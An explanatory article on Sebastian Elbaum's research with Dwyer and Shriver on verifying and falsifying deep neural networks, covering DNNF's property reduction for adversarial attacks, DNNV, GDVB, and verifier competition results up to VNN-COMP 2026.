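# Sebastian Elbaum's work on verifying and falsifying deep neural networks

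## What it means to verify or falsify a neural network

A deep neural network (DNN) is a function built from layers of simple units called neurons, whose weights come from training on data. Neural network verification attempts to prove statements about this function, such as that a network steering a car never outputs a steering angle of more than 30 degrees for any image in a given set. Falsification searches for an input that makes the statement false. Sebastian Elbaum, a professor of computer science at the University of Virginia, worked on both problems with Matthew Dwyer and students in their laboratory. Most of the results date from 2019 to 2021.

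The first paper in the series, *Refactoring Neural Networks for Verification* (Shriver, Xu and colleagues, August 2019), describes R4V, a method for shrinking a network until a verifier can handle it. *Systematic Generation of Diverse Benchmarks for DNN Verification* (Xu, Shriver and colleagues, 2020) presents GDVB, which generates test problems for verifiers. Three papers followed in 2021. *Reducing DNN Properties to Enable Falsification with Adversarial Attacks* (Shriver, Elbaum and Dwyer) presents DNNF, which lets attack algorithms look for violations of general properties. *DNNV* (Shriver, Elbaum and Dwyer) describes a tool of the same name that gives thirteen verifiers a common front end. The last, *Distribution Models for Falsification and Verification of DNNs* (Toledo, Shriver and colleagues), presents DFV, which confines the search to realistic inputs.

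The US National Science Foundation supported the work throughout, and the Army Research Laboratory and Army Research Office helped to fund the 2019 paper. In *Breakthroughs in DNN Verification*, a short note on a university web page, Elbaum lists the sponsors as "NSF, LM, and AFOSR". AFOSR is the Air Force Office of Scientific Research, and LM is presumably the defense company Lockheed Martin. He writes that verifiers can now handle richer properties and bigger, more complex networks, and can produce more relevant counterexamples because the search follows the distribution of real inputs. The claim about size needs qualifying, because most of the results on the largest networks in these papers came from falsifiers, while the verifiers ran out of time or memory or could not run at all.

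### Correctness problems and kinds of property

A network N takes a list of n numbers (the pixel values of an image, say) and returns a list of m numbers. A property φ of the network has two parts: a precondition φ_X on the input and a postcondition φ_Y on the output. The property holds if

for all x: φ_X(x) → φ_Y(N(x)).

The property holds if every input that meets the precondition gives an output that meets the postcondition. The network and the property together form a correctness problem, also called a verification problem. A counterexample is an input x that meets the precondition but whose output N(x) fails the postcondition. Ordinary testing can find a counterexample but cannot rule one out, because the set of possible inputs is effectively infinite.

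Shriver and colleagues sort properties by their postconditions. A robustness property applies to a classifier and requires all inputs in some region to receive the same class. For example, a picture of a stop sign should still be classified as a stop sign after a little noise is added. A reachability property limits the output values, so it also applies to networks that return a speed or an angle. Their example is a speed controller that must never request more than the vehicle's physical maximum. Differential properties compare two networks, typically an original and a compressed copy that should give the same output for every input.

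Properties can also be local or global, depending on the precondition. A local property covers only inputs near a chosen one. For example, the 2019 experiments required a steering angle within 10 degrees of a target for every image whose pixels each differed by at most 2 from a given test image. A global property, such as the speed limit, covers the whole input domain.

The terminology was not quite settled at the time. Xu and colleagues use "local robustness" for a requirement that a steering angle change by no more than 5 degrees when the image changes slightly. Under the 2021 definitions, this is a local reachability property because the network outputs a number rather than a class.

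Local robustness dominated the published benchmarks (collections of correctness problems for comparing tools) when Shriver and colleagues surveyed them for the DNNF paper. One likely reason is that it is easy to specify. Nobody can write a formula for all the images that show a wet road at dusk, so a local robustness property starts from one photograph of such a road and covers only images that differ slightly from it.

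### Three networks that recur

| Network | Task | Inputs | Outputs | Neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | Aircraft collision avoidance | 5 | 5 | 300 in each of 45 networks |
| DAVE-2 | Steering a car from camera images | 30,000 | 1 | 82,669 |
| DroNet | Steering a drone and predicting collisions | 40,000 | 2 | over 475,000 |

ACAS Xu is a family of 45 small networks, each with six layers of 50 neurons and five outputs that score the possible advisories to a pilot. The 2017 paper on Reluplex, one of the first verifiers, introduced these networks to the field along with ten properties that researchers have reused since. Xu and colleagues report seven inputs, while the 2021 papers report five. The full system has seven, but two of them only select which of the 45 networks to run, so each network takes five.

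DAVE-2 takes a color image of 100 by 100 pixels and returns a steering angle. Nearly all of its neurons are in five convolutional layers, which scan the image with small filters. The first layer alone has 55,296 neurons. Four much smaller fully connected layers follow. The original trained weights were never public, so the Virginia group used a version that other researchers had trained on a dataset from the online school Udacity. The experiments also use a reduced DAVE network with about 10,300 neurons.

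DroNet takes a 200-by-200-pixel grayscale image and returns a steering angle and the probability that the drone is about to hit something. Its training images came from a car and, for the collision task, from a camera on a bicycle. The network contains residual blocks, in which part of the signal skips a group of layers and rejoins afterwards. Many verifiers of the period could not process such blocks, even in small networks.

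### Why proof is expensive

Most of these networks use the ReLU activation function, max(0, x), which passes positive values and turns negative ones into zero, so each neuron is either on or off. Once the state of every neuron is fixed, the network computes a single linear function (plus a constant), and checking a property whose conditions are linear inequalities is routine. But n ReLU neurons have up to 2^n combinations of on and off. Even a small ACAS Xu network, with 300 neurons, has up to 2^300, or about 2 × 10^90. Guy Katz and colleagues, who built Reluplex, proved that the problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks, so there is probably no method that is fast on every instance.

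2^n is an upper bound on the number of cases, and real problems usually involve far fewer. When the precondition allows only a small region of inputs, many neurons are stable, meaning that they stay on or stay off across the whole region, and these need no case split. *Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification* (2024) uses this stability to speed up proofs. *Destabilizing Neurons to Generate Challenging Neural Network Verification Benchmarks* (2025) destabilizes neurons to make test problems harder. The number of neurons is therefore only a rough guide to difficulty, since the size of the input region also matters.

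In the 2019 paper, Neurify, then one of the best verifiers, spent an average of 5.6 hours on each of ten local properties of DAVE-2 and could not decide any of them. Planet, another verifier, could not decide any DroNet property within 24 hours. Shriver and colleagues responded by changing the network with R4V, which drops or shrinks layers according to a developer's specification, then uses distillation to train the smaller network to imitate the original. When they removed two fully connected layers from DAVE-2, Neurify proved all ten properties, each in just under three hours, and the new network's output differed from the original's by a mean squared error of only 0.003.

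Those two layers held 1,264 neurons, under 2% of the total. The retraining also changed every weight, and Xu and colleagues later found that the learned weights alone can alter how many properties a verifier settles, so the result does not establish that depth matters more than size. The proof covers only the smaller network, so a developer who wants the guarantee has to deploy that network rather than the original. The 2021 papers instead preserve the behavior of the network under study and reformulate the problem.

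These times are for tools from 2019. By November 2025, according to *Destabilizing Neurons to Generate Challenging Neural Network Verification Benchmarks*, many of the existing benchmarks had become trivial, while the harder ones often remained unsolvable.

### How verifiers work

*Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Strong and colleagues, 2020), a survey that the Virginia papers rely on, divides verifiers into three families: reachability, optimization and search. A toy network can show how they differ. It has one input x between 0 and 1, two hidden neurons that both compute max(0, x), and an output equal to the first neuron minus the second. The output is always 0. The property to prove is that it never exceeds 0.5.

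A reachability method pushes the whole set of allowed inputs through the network layer by layer and checks whether the resulting set of outputs lies inside the permitted region. The simplest version tracks an interval for each neuron. Here both hidden neurons range over [0, 1], so the computed interval for their difference is [−1, 1], and the method cannot exclude 0.9 because it doesn't track that the two neurons always move together. More complex shapes, such as zonotopes and polyhedra, can track such links but require more computation. The ERAN verifier belongs to this family.

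An optimization method treats the network as a set of constraints and finds the largest output that satisfies them. In the toy case the largest output is 0, which is below 0.5, so the property holds. MIPVerify solves the problem exactly, using a yes-or-no variable for each ReLU whose state is uncertain. Other tools loosen the constraints to run faster.

A search method breaks the problem into pieces and applies one of the other two techniques to each piece. If it splits the input range at 0.5, the crude interval calculation gives [−0.5, 0.5] on each half, which proves the property. Real tools may need an enormous number of splits, over the input region or over the states of individual ReLUs, so the running time can again grow exponentially. Reluplex and Planet work this way. The families are not sharply separated. The survey classifies Neurify as search with reachability, the GDVB paper classifies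 it as optimization, and the DNNV paper classifies it as search with optimization.

A verifier is *sound* if the property holds whenever the verifier reports that it does. It is *complete* if it never returns "unknown" and every violation it reports is real. All the methods in the survey by Liu and colleagues are sound, but those that approximate are often incomplete. For example, the output set computed by the interval method above extended past the limit. This could be due to approximation or a real violation, so the method should return "unknown". Even a complete verifier can reach its time limit without an answer. Many tools report whether a counterexample exists, so "sat" means that there is a violation and "unsat" means that the property holds.

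### How an adversarial attack searches

A falsifier gives up on proof altogether. The best-known falsifiers for neural networks are adversarial attacks, algorithms that start from an input and look for a small change that alters the classifier's answer. One that recurs in the Virginia experiments is projected gradient descent (PGD), from Aleksander Madry and colleagues. It begins at a random point in the allowed region. It then computes the gradient of a loss function with respect to the input, which gives, for every pixel at once, the direction of change that most hurts the correct answer. Each step has the form

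x ← Π(x + α · sign(∇L(x))),

where L is the loss, α the step size and Π the projection that moves any point outside the allowed region back to the nearest point inside it. The algorithm repeats this until the class changes or the steps run out, and can then start again from another random point. Two of the other attacks in the experiments are close relatives. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step, and the basic iterative method (BIM) takes many but always from the same starting point, so running it twice gains nothing.

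This scales because each step takes about as much computation as running the network forwards and backwards once. That computation grows roughly in line with the size of the network, and the attack doesn't have to work through the on-off combinations. The network's structure is also little obstacle, because an attack needs only gradients, which standard machine-learning software supplies for residual blocks as readily as for anything else. The developers of a verifier such as DeepPoly, by contrast, have to define a new approximation, and prove it correct, for each operation they want to support.

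Anyone can check a counterexample found by an attack by running the network on it. A failed attack is much less informative. PGD tries a finite number of points in a space that for DroNet has 40,000 dimensions, and it can get stuck where every small step makes the loss worse, or where the gradient is zero because the relevant neurons are inactive, even though a counterexample may be nearby. Even a hundred failed restarts would not prove that no counterexample exists, so Shriver and colleagues record a failed attack as "unknown".

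Because attacks and verifiers have opposite strengths, developers have combined them. *A DPLL(T) Framework for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2023) notes that easier benchmarks encourage verifier developers to add attacks as a fast path for false properties. But a standard attack searches only for a change of class, so it can falsify only robustness properties. It can't falsify a rule for DroNet that ties the steering angle to the probability of collision unless the rule is first rewritten as a question about classes, which is what DNNF does.

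## Turning general properties into targets for adversarial attacks

DNNF changes the problem given to adversarial attacks and keeps the attack algorithms as they are. It takes a network N and a property φ and builds one or more new networks, each of which classifies inputs as "no violation" (class 0) or "violation" (class 1). The new property is always that the network assigns class 0 to every input in the unit hypercube [0, 1]^n, meaning every list of n numbers between 0 and 1. This is a robustness property, so an adversarial attack can search for a violation of it. Shriver and colleagues call this rewriting "property reduction" and prove that N satisfies φ exactly when every new network satisfies the new property.

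### The construction

The method works for any property that a developer can write as linear inequalities joined by "and" and "or". For example, "class 3 has the highest score" is a set of linear inequalities between outputs, and a condition on an absolute value splits into two linear cases.

DNNF first negates the property to describe a counterexample. It then puts the negation into disjunctive normal form, which is a list of alternatives joined by "or", each made of conditions joined by "and". Each alternative, called a disjunct, describes one way to violate the property and becomes a separate problem. For a classifier with five outputs, the rule "the answer is always class 0" gives four problems, one for each other class. The rule "the answer is never class 0" gives only one, because a violation requires output 0 to match or beat all four other outputs at once.

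Next, DNNF writes each disjunct in the form Ax ≤ b, with variables on the left and constants on the right. It turns ≥ into ≤ by swapping the two sides. The vector x lists the network's m outputs followed by its n inputs, so A has m + n columns, with one row for each inequality.

The new network needs a front end, or prefix, because its inputs must come from the unit hypercube while the property may allow a different range. DNNF finds the lowest and highest values, lb and ub, that the disjunct allows for each input, and adds a layer that computes

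x_i = lb_i + (ub_i − lb_i) · z_i,

where z_i runs from 0 to 1. In an ACAS Xu property that Shriver and colleagues use as an example in their replication package, the first input must lie between 0.6 and 0.68, so the layer computes 0.6 + 0.08z. An attack can then move freely within the hypercube without leaving these limits.

The last piece is a suffix of two layers. DNNF copies the original inputs past the network and joins them to its outputs, so the suffix can also check conditions that link inputs to outputs. The first layer computes ReLU(Ax − b), with one neuron for each inequality that a violation must satisfy. A neuron outputs 0 if its inequality holds, and otherwise the amount by which it fails. The second layer has two outputs, the sum of these neurons and a constant 0. If the sum is above 0, at least one inequality fails and the answer is class 0. If the sum is 0, every inequality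 holds and the input violates the original property.

A violation therefore appears as a tie between the two outputs, and the software has to count a tie as class 1. When the team connected TensorFuzz, a tool that mutates inputs at random, they had it check whether the first output is less than or equal to the second.

### The DroNet example

Shriver and colleagues illustrate the method with the drone network DroNet, which should not make a drone swerve when its path is clear. Specifically, if the predicted probability of collision P is at most 0.1, the steering angle S must stay between −5 and 5 degrees.

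The negation is P ≤ 0.1 and (S < −5 or S > 5). Its disjunctive normal form has two alternatives, "P ≤ 0.1 and S < −5" and "P ≤ 0.1 and S > 5", and each becomes a separate problem. If negative angles mean left, the first describes an unjustified left turn and the second an unjustified right turn. In both problems, the prefix leaves the pixels unchanged, multiplying each by 1 and adding 0, because they already run from 0 to 1.

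For the left turn, the suffix computes

ReLU(P − 0.1) + ReLU(S + 5).

Three possible outputs of DroNet show how this works:

| P | S | ReLU(P − 0.1) | ReLU(S + 5) | Sum | Violation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | −8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| 0.05 | 2 | 0 | 7 | 7 | No |
| 0.3 | −8 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | No |

In the last row the drone turns sharply, but the risk of collision is high enough for the rule not to apply. The right-turn problem is the same except that its second term is ReLU(5 − S).

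The sum also turns a yes-or-no rule into a quantity the attack can reduce. At (0.05, 2) the sum is 7, and its gradient shows how to change the pixels so that S falls towards −5. If P rises above 0.1 along the way, the first term becomes positive and the gradient also pushes P back down.

The two terms have different units, though, so a change of one degree in S counts as much as a change in P from 0 to 1. The choice of units doesn't affect which inputs are violations, but it can affect the path of the search. In the released tool, Shriver and colleagues measure steering in radians, with a limit of 0.0873, and apply the collision limit to the raw score before the network converts it to a probability. A raw score of −2.197 corresponds to P = 0.1. In their example run, PGD found a violation after searching for 0.69 seconds, and the whole run took 2.33 seconds.

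### Why the new problems are equivalent to the old one

Suppose the original property is false. Then some input satisfies at least one disjunct of its negation. The prefix for that disjunct maps the hypercube onto a box containing every input the disjunct allows, so some point z in the hypercube maps to this input. All the disjunct's inequalities hold for this input, so every ReLU outputs 0 and z violates the new property.

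The other direction relies on the fact that a sum of non-negative numbers is 0 only if each of them is 0. If an attack finds a z with sum 0, all the inequalities hold, and passing z through the prefix gives a counterexample to the original property. (The published proof inverts the prefix, which is impossible if a property fixes an input at a single value. The conclusion survives, because every z then maps to that value.)

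The suffix can only test "less than or equal to", so DNNF has to convert strict inequalities. An angle of exactly −5 degrees is allowed, so a violation requires S < −5. DNNF replaces −5 with the largest number below it that the computer can represent, which is about −5.0000005 in 32-bit arithmetic. There is no largest real number below −5, since another is always closer. The theorem therefore applies to networks as computers run them, in floating-point arithmetic, whereas many verifiers analyze an idealized network with exact real numbers.

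Rounding still causes trouble in practice. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) explains how this annual competition for verifiers changed its rules on counterexamples this year. Two programs can compute slightly different outputs for the same input, so a counterexample near the boundary may be valid in one and not in the other. The organizers now rerun every reported counterexample in one fixed environment. If the counterexample's output misses the required condition by no more than 0.0001, the tool still gets full points, but the organizers don't treat the result as refuting another tool's proof. That tolerance is about 200 times as large as DNNF's adjustment to −5.

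The same construction can also let a verifier that accepts only one type of property work on many others. *Property Reduction*, a documentation page for the team's verification framework, DNNV, describes a variant that produces reachability problems instead. Only the final property changes, and it now requires the first output to always be greater than 0.

### What the 2021 experiments found

Shriver and colleagues first checked how many published properties the method could express. They collected 17 benchmarks from papers on verifiers and from the first VNN-COMP, and the algorithm fully supports 16 of them. The exception has two properties of an adaptive cruise control system that concern behavior over time. They think that unrolling the time steps could let the algorithm support such properties, but they left this for later. The DNNF program fully supports 13 of the 17, because it accepts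 only box-shaped input regions, with a separate range for each input. This rules out 150 of the 200 published DAVE properties, including those about changes in brightness and contrast.

Coverage of published benchmarks isn't a demanding test, however, because about 92% of the 6,631 properties in the survey are local robustness properties, the type that attacks were designed for. The reduction matters for the remaining properties and for those not yet in any benchmark.

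The team therefore built two benchmarks. GHPR, short for global halfspace-polytope reachability, has 30 problems. Twenty concern two networks that classify handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. These problems require the scores for two given digits to be closer to each other than to the score for a third. The other ten, which Toledo and colleagues list in full, concern DroNet. The permitted steering angle widens as the probability of collision rises, from 5 degrees either way when the probability is at most 0.1 to 90 degrees when it is above 0.9.

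CIFAR-EQ has 291 differential properties for a pair of networks that classify small color photographs. One network has 62,464 neurons and the other, a ResNet-18, has more than 588,000. To apply the reduction, DNNF joins the two into one network with a separate path for each. Ninety-one of the properties are global, a type of differential property that the authors had not found in any earlier benchmark.

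They then ran six falsifiers: TensorFuzz and five attacks (LBFGS, FGSM, BIM, DeepFool and PGD). Because PGD starts from random points, they repeated it until it succeeded or time ran out, and ran the other attacks once each. They compared the falsifiers with four verifiers, Reluplex, Planet, ERAN and Neurify, and also considered ReluDiff, a verifier for differential properties. Each job had one hour, eight processor cores and 64 GB of memory.

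On three of the benchmarks, the combined results were as follows:

| Benchmark | Problems | Violations found by falsifiers | Violations found by verifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAVE | 100 | 82 | 33 |
| GHPR-MNIST | 20 | 20 | 17 |
| GHPR-DroNet | 10 | 10 | 0 |

On DAVE, the falsifiers found 82 violations, including all 33 that the verifiers found. The verifiers did well on ACAS Xu, whose networks are very small. Neurify was often faster there than the falsifiers, which found only three violations that the verifiers had missed. None of the verifiers could run on CIFAR-EQ. PGD found the most violations on that benchmark, and three other falsifiers each found at least one that no other method did. Across all benchmarks and falsifiers, the median time to find a violation was 16 seconds.

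No falsifier was best on every benchmark. On ACAS Xu, where each network has five inputs, TensorFuzz found more violations than any of the attacks. It found none on DAVE, which has 30,000 inputs. Elbaum and his coauthors suspect that TensorFuzz's random mutation cannot cover such a large input space.

DAVE also served as a test of scale, because the same 50 properties apply to the reduced network and the original. Neurify found 33 violations on the reduced network and timed out on the other 17 properties. On the original, it ran out of memory before finding any violations, and the other verifiers found none either. The falsifiers' median time was nearly the same on both networks, at 20.2 seconds on the reduced one and 20.7 on the original.

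Those two medians cover different sets of successes. DeepFool, for example, found 44 violations on the small network and none on the large one. The times also include transforming the property, which may hide some increase in search time. Still, small timing differences wouldn't change the main result, which is that an eightfold increase in neurons stopped every verifier while several attacks kept working at about the same speed.

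### How fair was the comparison?

Several of the verifiers' zeros occurred because the verifiers did not support the network being tested. None of the four verifiers supported DroNet's residual blocks, so the score of 10 to 0 shows that attacks accept more kinds of network, but it does not show which method searches better. The same applies to CIFAR-EQ, where the four general verifiers could not handle a network with two parallel paths and ReluDiff accepted only fully connected layers.

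Outside ACAS Xu, the six falsifiers were in effect compared with only one verifier, Neurify, because the other three found no violations there. ERAN, in the configuration used, tries to prove properties and can't produce counterexamples. Planet found none on any benchmark and crashed on almost 20% of the problems. Reluplex could run only on ACAS Xu. The score also counts only violations, so verifiers got no credit for proofs.

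The authors built GHPR and CIFAR-EQ themselves, partly to include property types that existing benchmarks lacked. That was reasonable, but it meant testing the tool on problems chosen because they required it. The global properties are also easier targets in one respect, since an attack may use any image, including one that no camera would produce.

DAVE is the best evidence for the method, because the properties came from Neurify's own evaluation and Neurify could process both networks. Many of its violations were easy to find, though, and even the single-step FGSM found 69. *The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)* by Bak, Liu and Johnson (2021) describes how the organizers accounted for this problem in their scoring rules. A tool earned 10 points for a violation that random tests and simple attacks had missed, but only 1 point for one that those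 methods could find.

The falsifiers were at a disadvantage because their attacks ran on default settings, apart from a few values that LBFGS and DeepFool needed to run. Shriver and colleagues suggest that better settings might have kept DeepFool from failing on the large DAVE network.

These objections don't undermine the paper's practical advice to run many falsifiers in parallel, stop at the first violation, and run verifiers alongside them. A developer who needs a guarantee still needs a verifier. The experiments support this division of labor more strongly than any ranking of the two methods.

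### Attacks inside current verifiers

Shriver, Elbaum and Dwyer entered DNNF in VNN-COMP 2021 as a pure falsifier. Verifier developers were already using adversarial attacks too. Bak and colleagues report that, in the same competition, ERAN's incomplete mode ran a PGD attack before attempting a proof. The developers of OVAL, another verifier, had themselves adapted an attack to general properties.

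This is now standard practice in the leading tools. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes three stages that α,β-CROWN, the winner of VNN-COMP 2026, typically follows. The verifier first runs PGD from a large batch of starting points to reduce the margin by which the property holds, and stops if it finds a violation. That margin serves the same purpose as the sum in DNNF's suffix. If the attack fails, the verifier computes bounds on the output and checks whether they prove the property. If they don't, it uses branch-and-bound, which splits the problem into smaller pieces and bounds each one. It also attacks the pieces during this stage, because a counterexample may be easier to find in a smaller region.

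The opening attack finds most of the violations. Davis and Wu (2026), in *Learning Lookahead Lemmas for Neural Network Verification*, ran α,β-CROWN on four image benchmarks, and PGD found all 307 of the violations that turned up before branch-and-bound began, in an average of 2.4 seconds or less on each benchmark. Davis and Wu note that a proof has to cover the whole input region, while a violation needs only one point. But 88 other problems in their baseline runs timed out, and if any of those properties are false, the attack missed the violation too.

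SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry in VNN-COMP 2026, gives a sense of how far attacks go on their own. It runs PGD, then tries to prove the property from bounds, and gives up if that fails. Ladner and colleagues report 1,007 violations and 544 proofs for SuperSimple, against 1,182 violations and 1,982 proofs for the winner, α,β-CROWN. SuperSimple took part in fewer benchmarks (17, against 24), which probably explains some of both gaps. Even so, a sophisticated verifier improves on this simple method mainly by proving more properties.

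Branch-and-bound can also be a good way to find violations. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (Zhang, Bandara and colleagues, 2025) describes Oliva, which first examines the pieces of the problem most likely to contain a counterexample. On 690 problems, it was up to 80 times faster than existing approaches, and it was particularly efficient when the property was false. Unlike an attack, it can also prove the property if no piece contains a violation.

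Shriver has since returned to the reduction in Agate, a new verifier that he entered in VNN-COMP 2026. Its transformation resembles DNNF's but combines all the subproblems into a single network, so the DroNet rule would need one network instead of two. Agate runs an attack and a simple branch-and-bound method in parallel, much as the 2021 paper recommended. A late bug corrupted the counterexamples Agate reported, leaving it with 955 incorrect results and a score of 0, which put it in last place. Shriver has fixed the bug, but the competition results don't show how well the combined reduction finds violations. The 254 properties that Agate proved came from the branch-and-bound method.

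## Running many verifiers on one problem, and measuring where they stop scaling

Shriver and colleagues recommend running many verifiers on the same problem, but in 2021 this was hard because almost every verifier had its own input format. Reluplex and Neurify had their properties hard-coded, so a new property meant new code. MIPVerify expected a program in Julia. The DAVE steering problems existed only in Neurify's format, which Shriver and colleagues note is why no other verifier had used them. DNNV converts between formats. GDVB, from 2020, shows where a verifier stops scaling.

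### The DNNV pipeline

The user supplies a network, a property and the name of a verifier. The network comes in ONNX, a file format that most machine-learning software can export. The property comes in DNNP, a small language embedded in Python. A local robustness property in DNNP closely follows its mathematical form:

for all x′: ‖x′ − x‖∞ < ε → argmax N(x′) = argmax N(x).

Here x is a chosen image, every pixel of x′ must be within ε of the same pixel in x, and argmax picks the class with the highest score. A DNNP file can load x with the same Python code the developers used in training. The user can set ε on the command line, so one file covers many images and values of ε.

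DNNV then simplifies the network by replacing operations that few verifiers accept with equivalent ones that more of them do. Batch normalization is the main example. In each channel, a convolution computes y = w·x + b, and batch normalization rescales the result to

γ(y − μ)/σ + β,

where μ and σ are a mean and standard deviation recorded during training, and γ and β are learned. After training all four are constants, so the two steps amount to a single convolution with weights w′ = (γ/σ)w and bias b′ = γ(b − μ)/σ + β. For example, if w = 2, b = 1, μ = 3, σ = 4, γ = 2 and β = 5, the new weight is 1 and the new bias is 4. An input of 3 gives 7 either way. Neurify and Marabou, which had no support for batch normalization, can process the merged version. Six other simplifications do similar work, such as deleting operations that have no effect.

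Next, DNNV reduces the property for verifiers that accept only robustness or reachability problems. It then translates the problem into the verifier's format and runs the verifier. The result is "sat" for a violation, "unsat" for a proof, "unknown", or an error message with a reason. If the verifier reports a violation, DNNV checks it by running the network on the counterexample. This catches false alarms, but DNNV has no similar check for false proofs.

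To measure DNNV's benefit, Shriver and colleagues collected 19 benchmarks from papers on its thirteen verifiers, which gave 247 pairs of verifier and benchmark. They excluded 24 pairs in which the verifier could not handle the network's activation functions, leaving 223. The verifier supported the benchmark in 68 of these pairs (30%) without DNNV and in 166 (74%) with it. The number of supported benchmarks rose from 5 to 16 for Planet and from 1 to 13 for nnenum.

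"Supported" means only that the verifier can run on the benchmark. DNNV let almost every verifier run on the DAVE problems, but in the DNNF experiments only Neurify found any violations there. DNNV also cannot add support for an operation that has no simpler equivalent, so Reluplex still could not process convolutions, and many verifiers still could not process residual blocks. Planet could run a collision-detection benchmark directly but not through DNNV, because ONNX, the common format, could not represent one of the network's pooling operations.

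### From DNNP to VNN-LIB

The field settled on a different property language, VNN-LIB, which VNN-COMP adopted in 2021. It pairs an ONNX network with a text file that describes a counterexample through inequalities on the inputs (X0, X1, ...) and outputs (Y0, Y1, ...). Shriver and colleagues objected at the time that the draft allowed only one flat list of inputs and one of outputs, and that it covered only 17 ONNX operations, compared with DNNV's 31.

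Similar complaints led to a new version five years later. In *VNN-LIB 2.0*, Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) write that version 1.0 had no formal grammar, so developers implemented incompatible variants. Version 1.0 also could not express a property of two networks, so users had to merge the networks into one file, as DNNF does for its differential properties. The file they verified was therefore not the one they deployed. Version 1.0 also did not specify whether a verifier should treat numbers as exact reals or as floating-point values. Version 2.0 allows several networks, each with several inputs and outputs, and states their numeric types. It also defines exactly which mathematical problem a file represents.

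Its developers announced the release in December 2025 on *vnn-list*, the field's mailing list. By the 2026 competition, every benchmark in the main track had a version in the new format.

DNNV appears to be little used now. Of the thirteen verifiers in the 2021 paper, only nnenum entered VNN-COMP 2026, where it came eleventh in the main track. No entrant's description mentions DNNV. Shriver's Agate reads VNN-LIB.

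### Generating problems that cover pairs of factors

Xu and colleagues built GDVB because verifier developers were choosing their own test problems, which risks favoring their own tools. They first tested nine features of a problem to see which affect verifiers: the number of neurons, the number of layers, the type of layer, the activation function, the number of inputs, the range of values each input can take, the size of the property's input region, the location of that region, and the learned weights. Each trial changed one feature and held the others fixed. In one, they spread 16, 64 or 256 neurons over four layers, and the verifier Planet took longer with more neurons.

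Each of the nine factors affected at least one verifier, but the effects differed between verifiers. Enlarging the input region slowed Reluplex but made no difference to Neurify. BaB, a branch-and-bound verifier, settled more problems when the network had more inputs, while Reluplex was unaffected. The study was designed to find any case in which a factor mattered, so it doesn't rank the factors or show how they interact.

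Interactions are the reason for GDVB's design. Testing every combination of factors is too expensive, so GDVB uses a covering array, a table in which every pair of factor levels appears at least once. Xu and colleagues give an example with three factors, each at 100% or 50% of its value in DAVE-2:

| Problem | Neurons | Convolutional layers | Fully connected layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
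| 2 | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 50% | 100% | 50% |
| 4 | 50% | 50% | 100% |

Any two columns contain all four combinations of 100% and 50%, so four problems cover every pair of levels that all eight would. The saving grows quickly with more factors. The full DAVE-2 experiment had seven factors with five or six levels each, or 112,500 combinations before exclusions, and GDVB covered the permitted pairs with 44 problems. However, testing only pairs can miss an effect that requires three particular levels at once. In the small example, none of the four problems has all three factors at 50%.

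GDVB builds each problem by using R4V to resize and retrain a real "seed" network. R4V can change the network's layers as well as its number of convolutional filters and inputs. For problem 3, GDVB would drop two of DAVE-2's four fully connected layers and cut the remaining layers to about half their size. Because training is partly random, the team trained every network five times.

They ran nine verifiers with a limit of four hours per problem. The averages over the five trainings were as follows:

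| Verifier | Solved, MNIST seed (of 30) | Solved, DAVE-2 seed (of 44) |
|---|---|---|
| Neurify | 22.0 | 19.2 |
| ERAN (DeepPoly) | 21.0 | 18.4 |
| ERAN (RefinePoly) | 12.6 | 10.2 |
| ERAN (DeepZono) | 11.4 | 7.2 |
| ERAN (RefineZono) | 10.2 | 5.8 |
| Planet | 7.0 | 3.4 |
| Reluplex | 3.2 | 4.4 |
| BaB | 0.2 | 0 |
| BaBSB | 0 | 0 |

The MNIST seed is a digit classifier with 48,074 neurons. The best verifier solved under half of the DAVE-2 problems, even though most of the networks in those problems are smaller than DAVE-2 itself. RefineZono and RefinePoly, which extend DeepZono and DeepPoly, solved fewer problems than the originals. Xu and colleagues attribute this to networks with more layers, and note that a benchmark of shallow networks might not have revealed it.

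These failures mostly reflect the difficulty of the problems rather than features the verifiers lacked. The team did not vary the activation function in the generated problems because, of the verifiers tested, only ERAN supported anything but ReLU, and the others would have been unable to run on much of the benchmark.

### What verifiers handled in 2026

VNN-COMP has since taken over the comparison of verifiers. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report 8 teams and 16 benchmarks in the regular track. In 2026 the regular track had 13 tools and 24 benchmarks, with 3,373 problems. According to Ladner and colleagues, α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of these problems, or 94%. Nearly a third of the problems come from a single benchmark of very small text classifiers, and α,β-CROWN solved all of those. Without that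 benchmark, it solved 91%.

Progress is clearest on ACAS Xu, where verification originally took from seconds to days and some runs never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 problems with a limit of 116 seconds per problem. The properties have also become more varied and now include limits on constraint violations in power-grid predictions (68 of 69 solved by α,β-CROWN) and the reliability of an object detector (66 of 72).

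Neither DAVE-2 nor DroNet is in the 2026 competition, so it doesn't show directly whether today's verifiers could handle the networks that defeated those of 2021. It does show that size alone no longer predicts failure:

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Average time limit | Solved by α,β-CROWN | Solved by PyRAT (third place) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGGNet16 (photographs) | 138 million | 150,528 | 20 min | 18 of 18 | 15 of 18 |
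| CIFAR-100 (photographs) | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 s | 160 of 200 | 119 of 200 |
| ViT (photographs) | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 100 s | 123 of 200 | 70 of 200 |
| ACAS Xu (aircraft) | 13,000 | 5 | 116 s | 186 of 186 | 186 of 186 |
| LSNC-ReLU (drone stability) | 275 | 6 | about 30 s | 80 of 80 | 8 of 80 |

The largest network here has about 65 times as many parameters as DAVE-2, and α,β-CROWN proved every property of it, though some of these properties let only a single pixel vary and the time limit was generous. Almost every tool failed to prove any property of a network with only 275 parameters. The exceptions were α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck, the runner-up. That network's properties require a controller to keep a drone stable across whole regions of possible states, which is much broader than robustness around one image.

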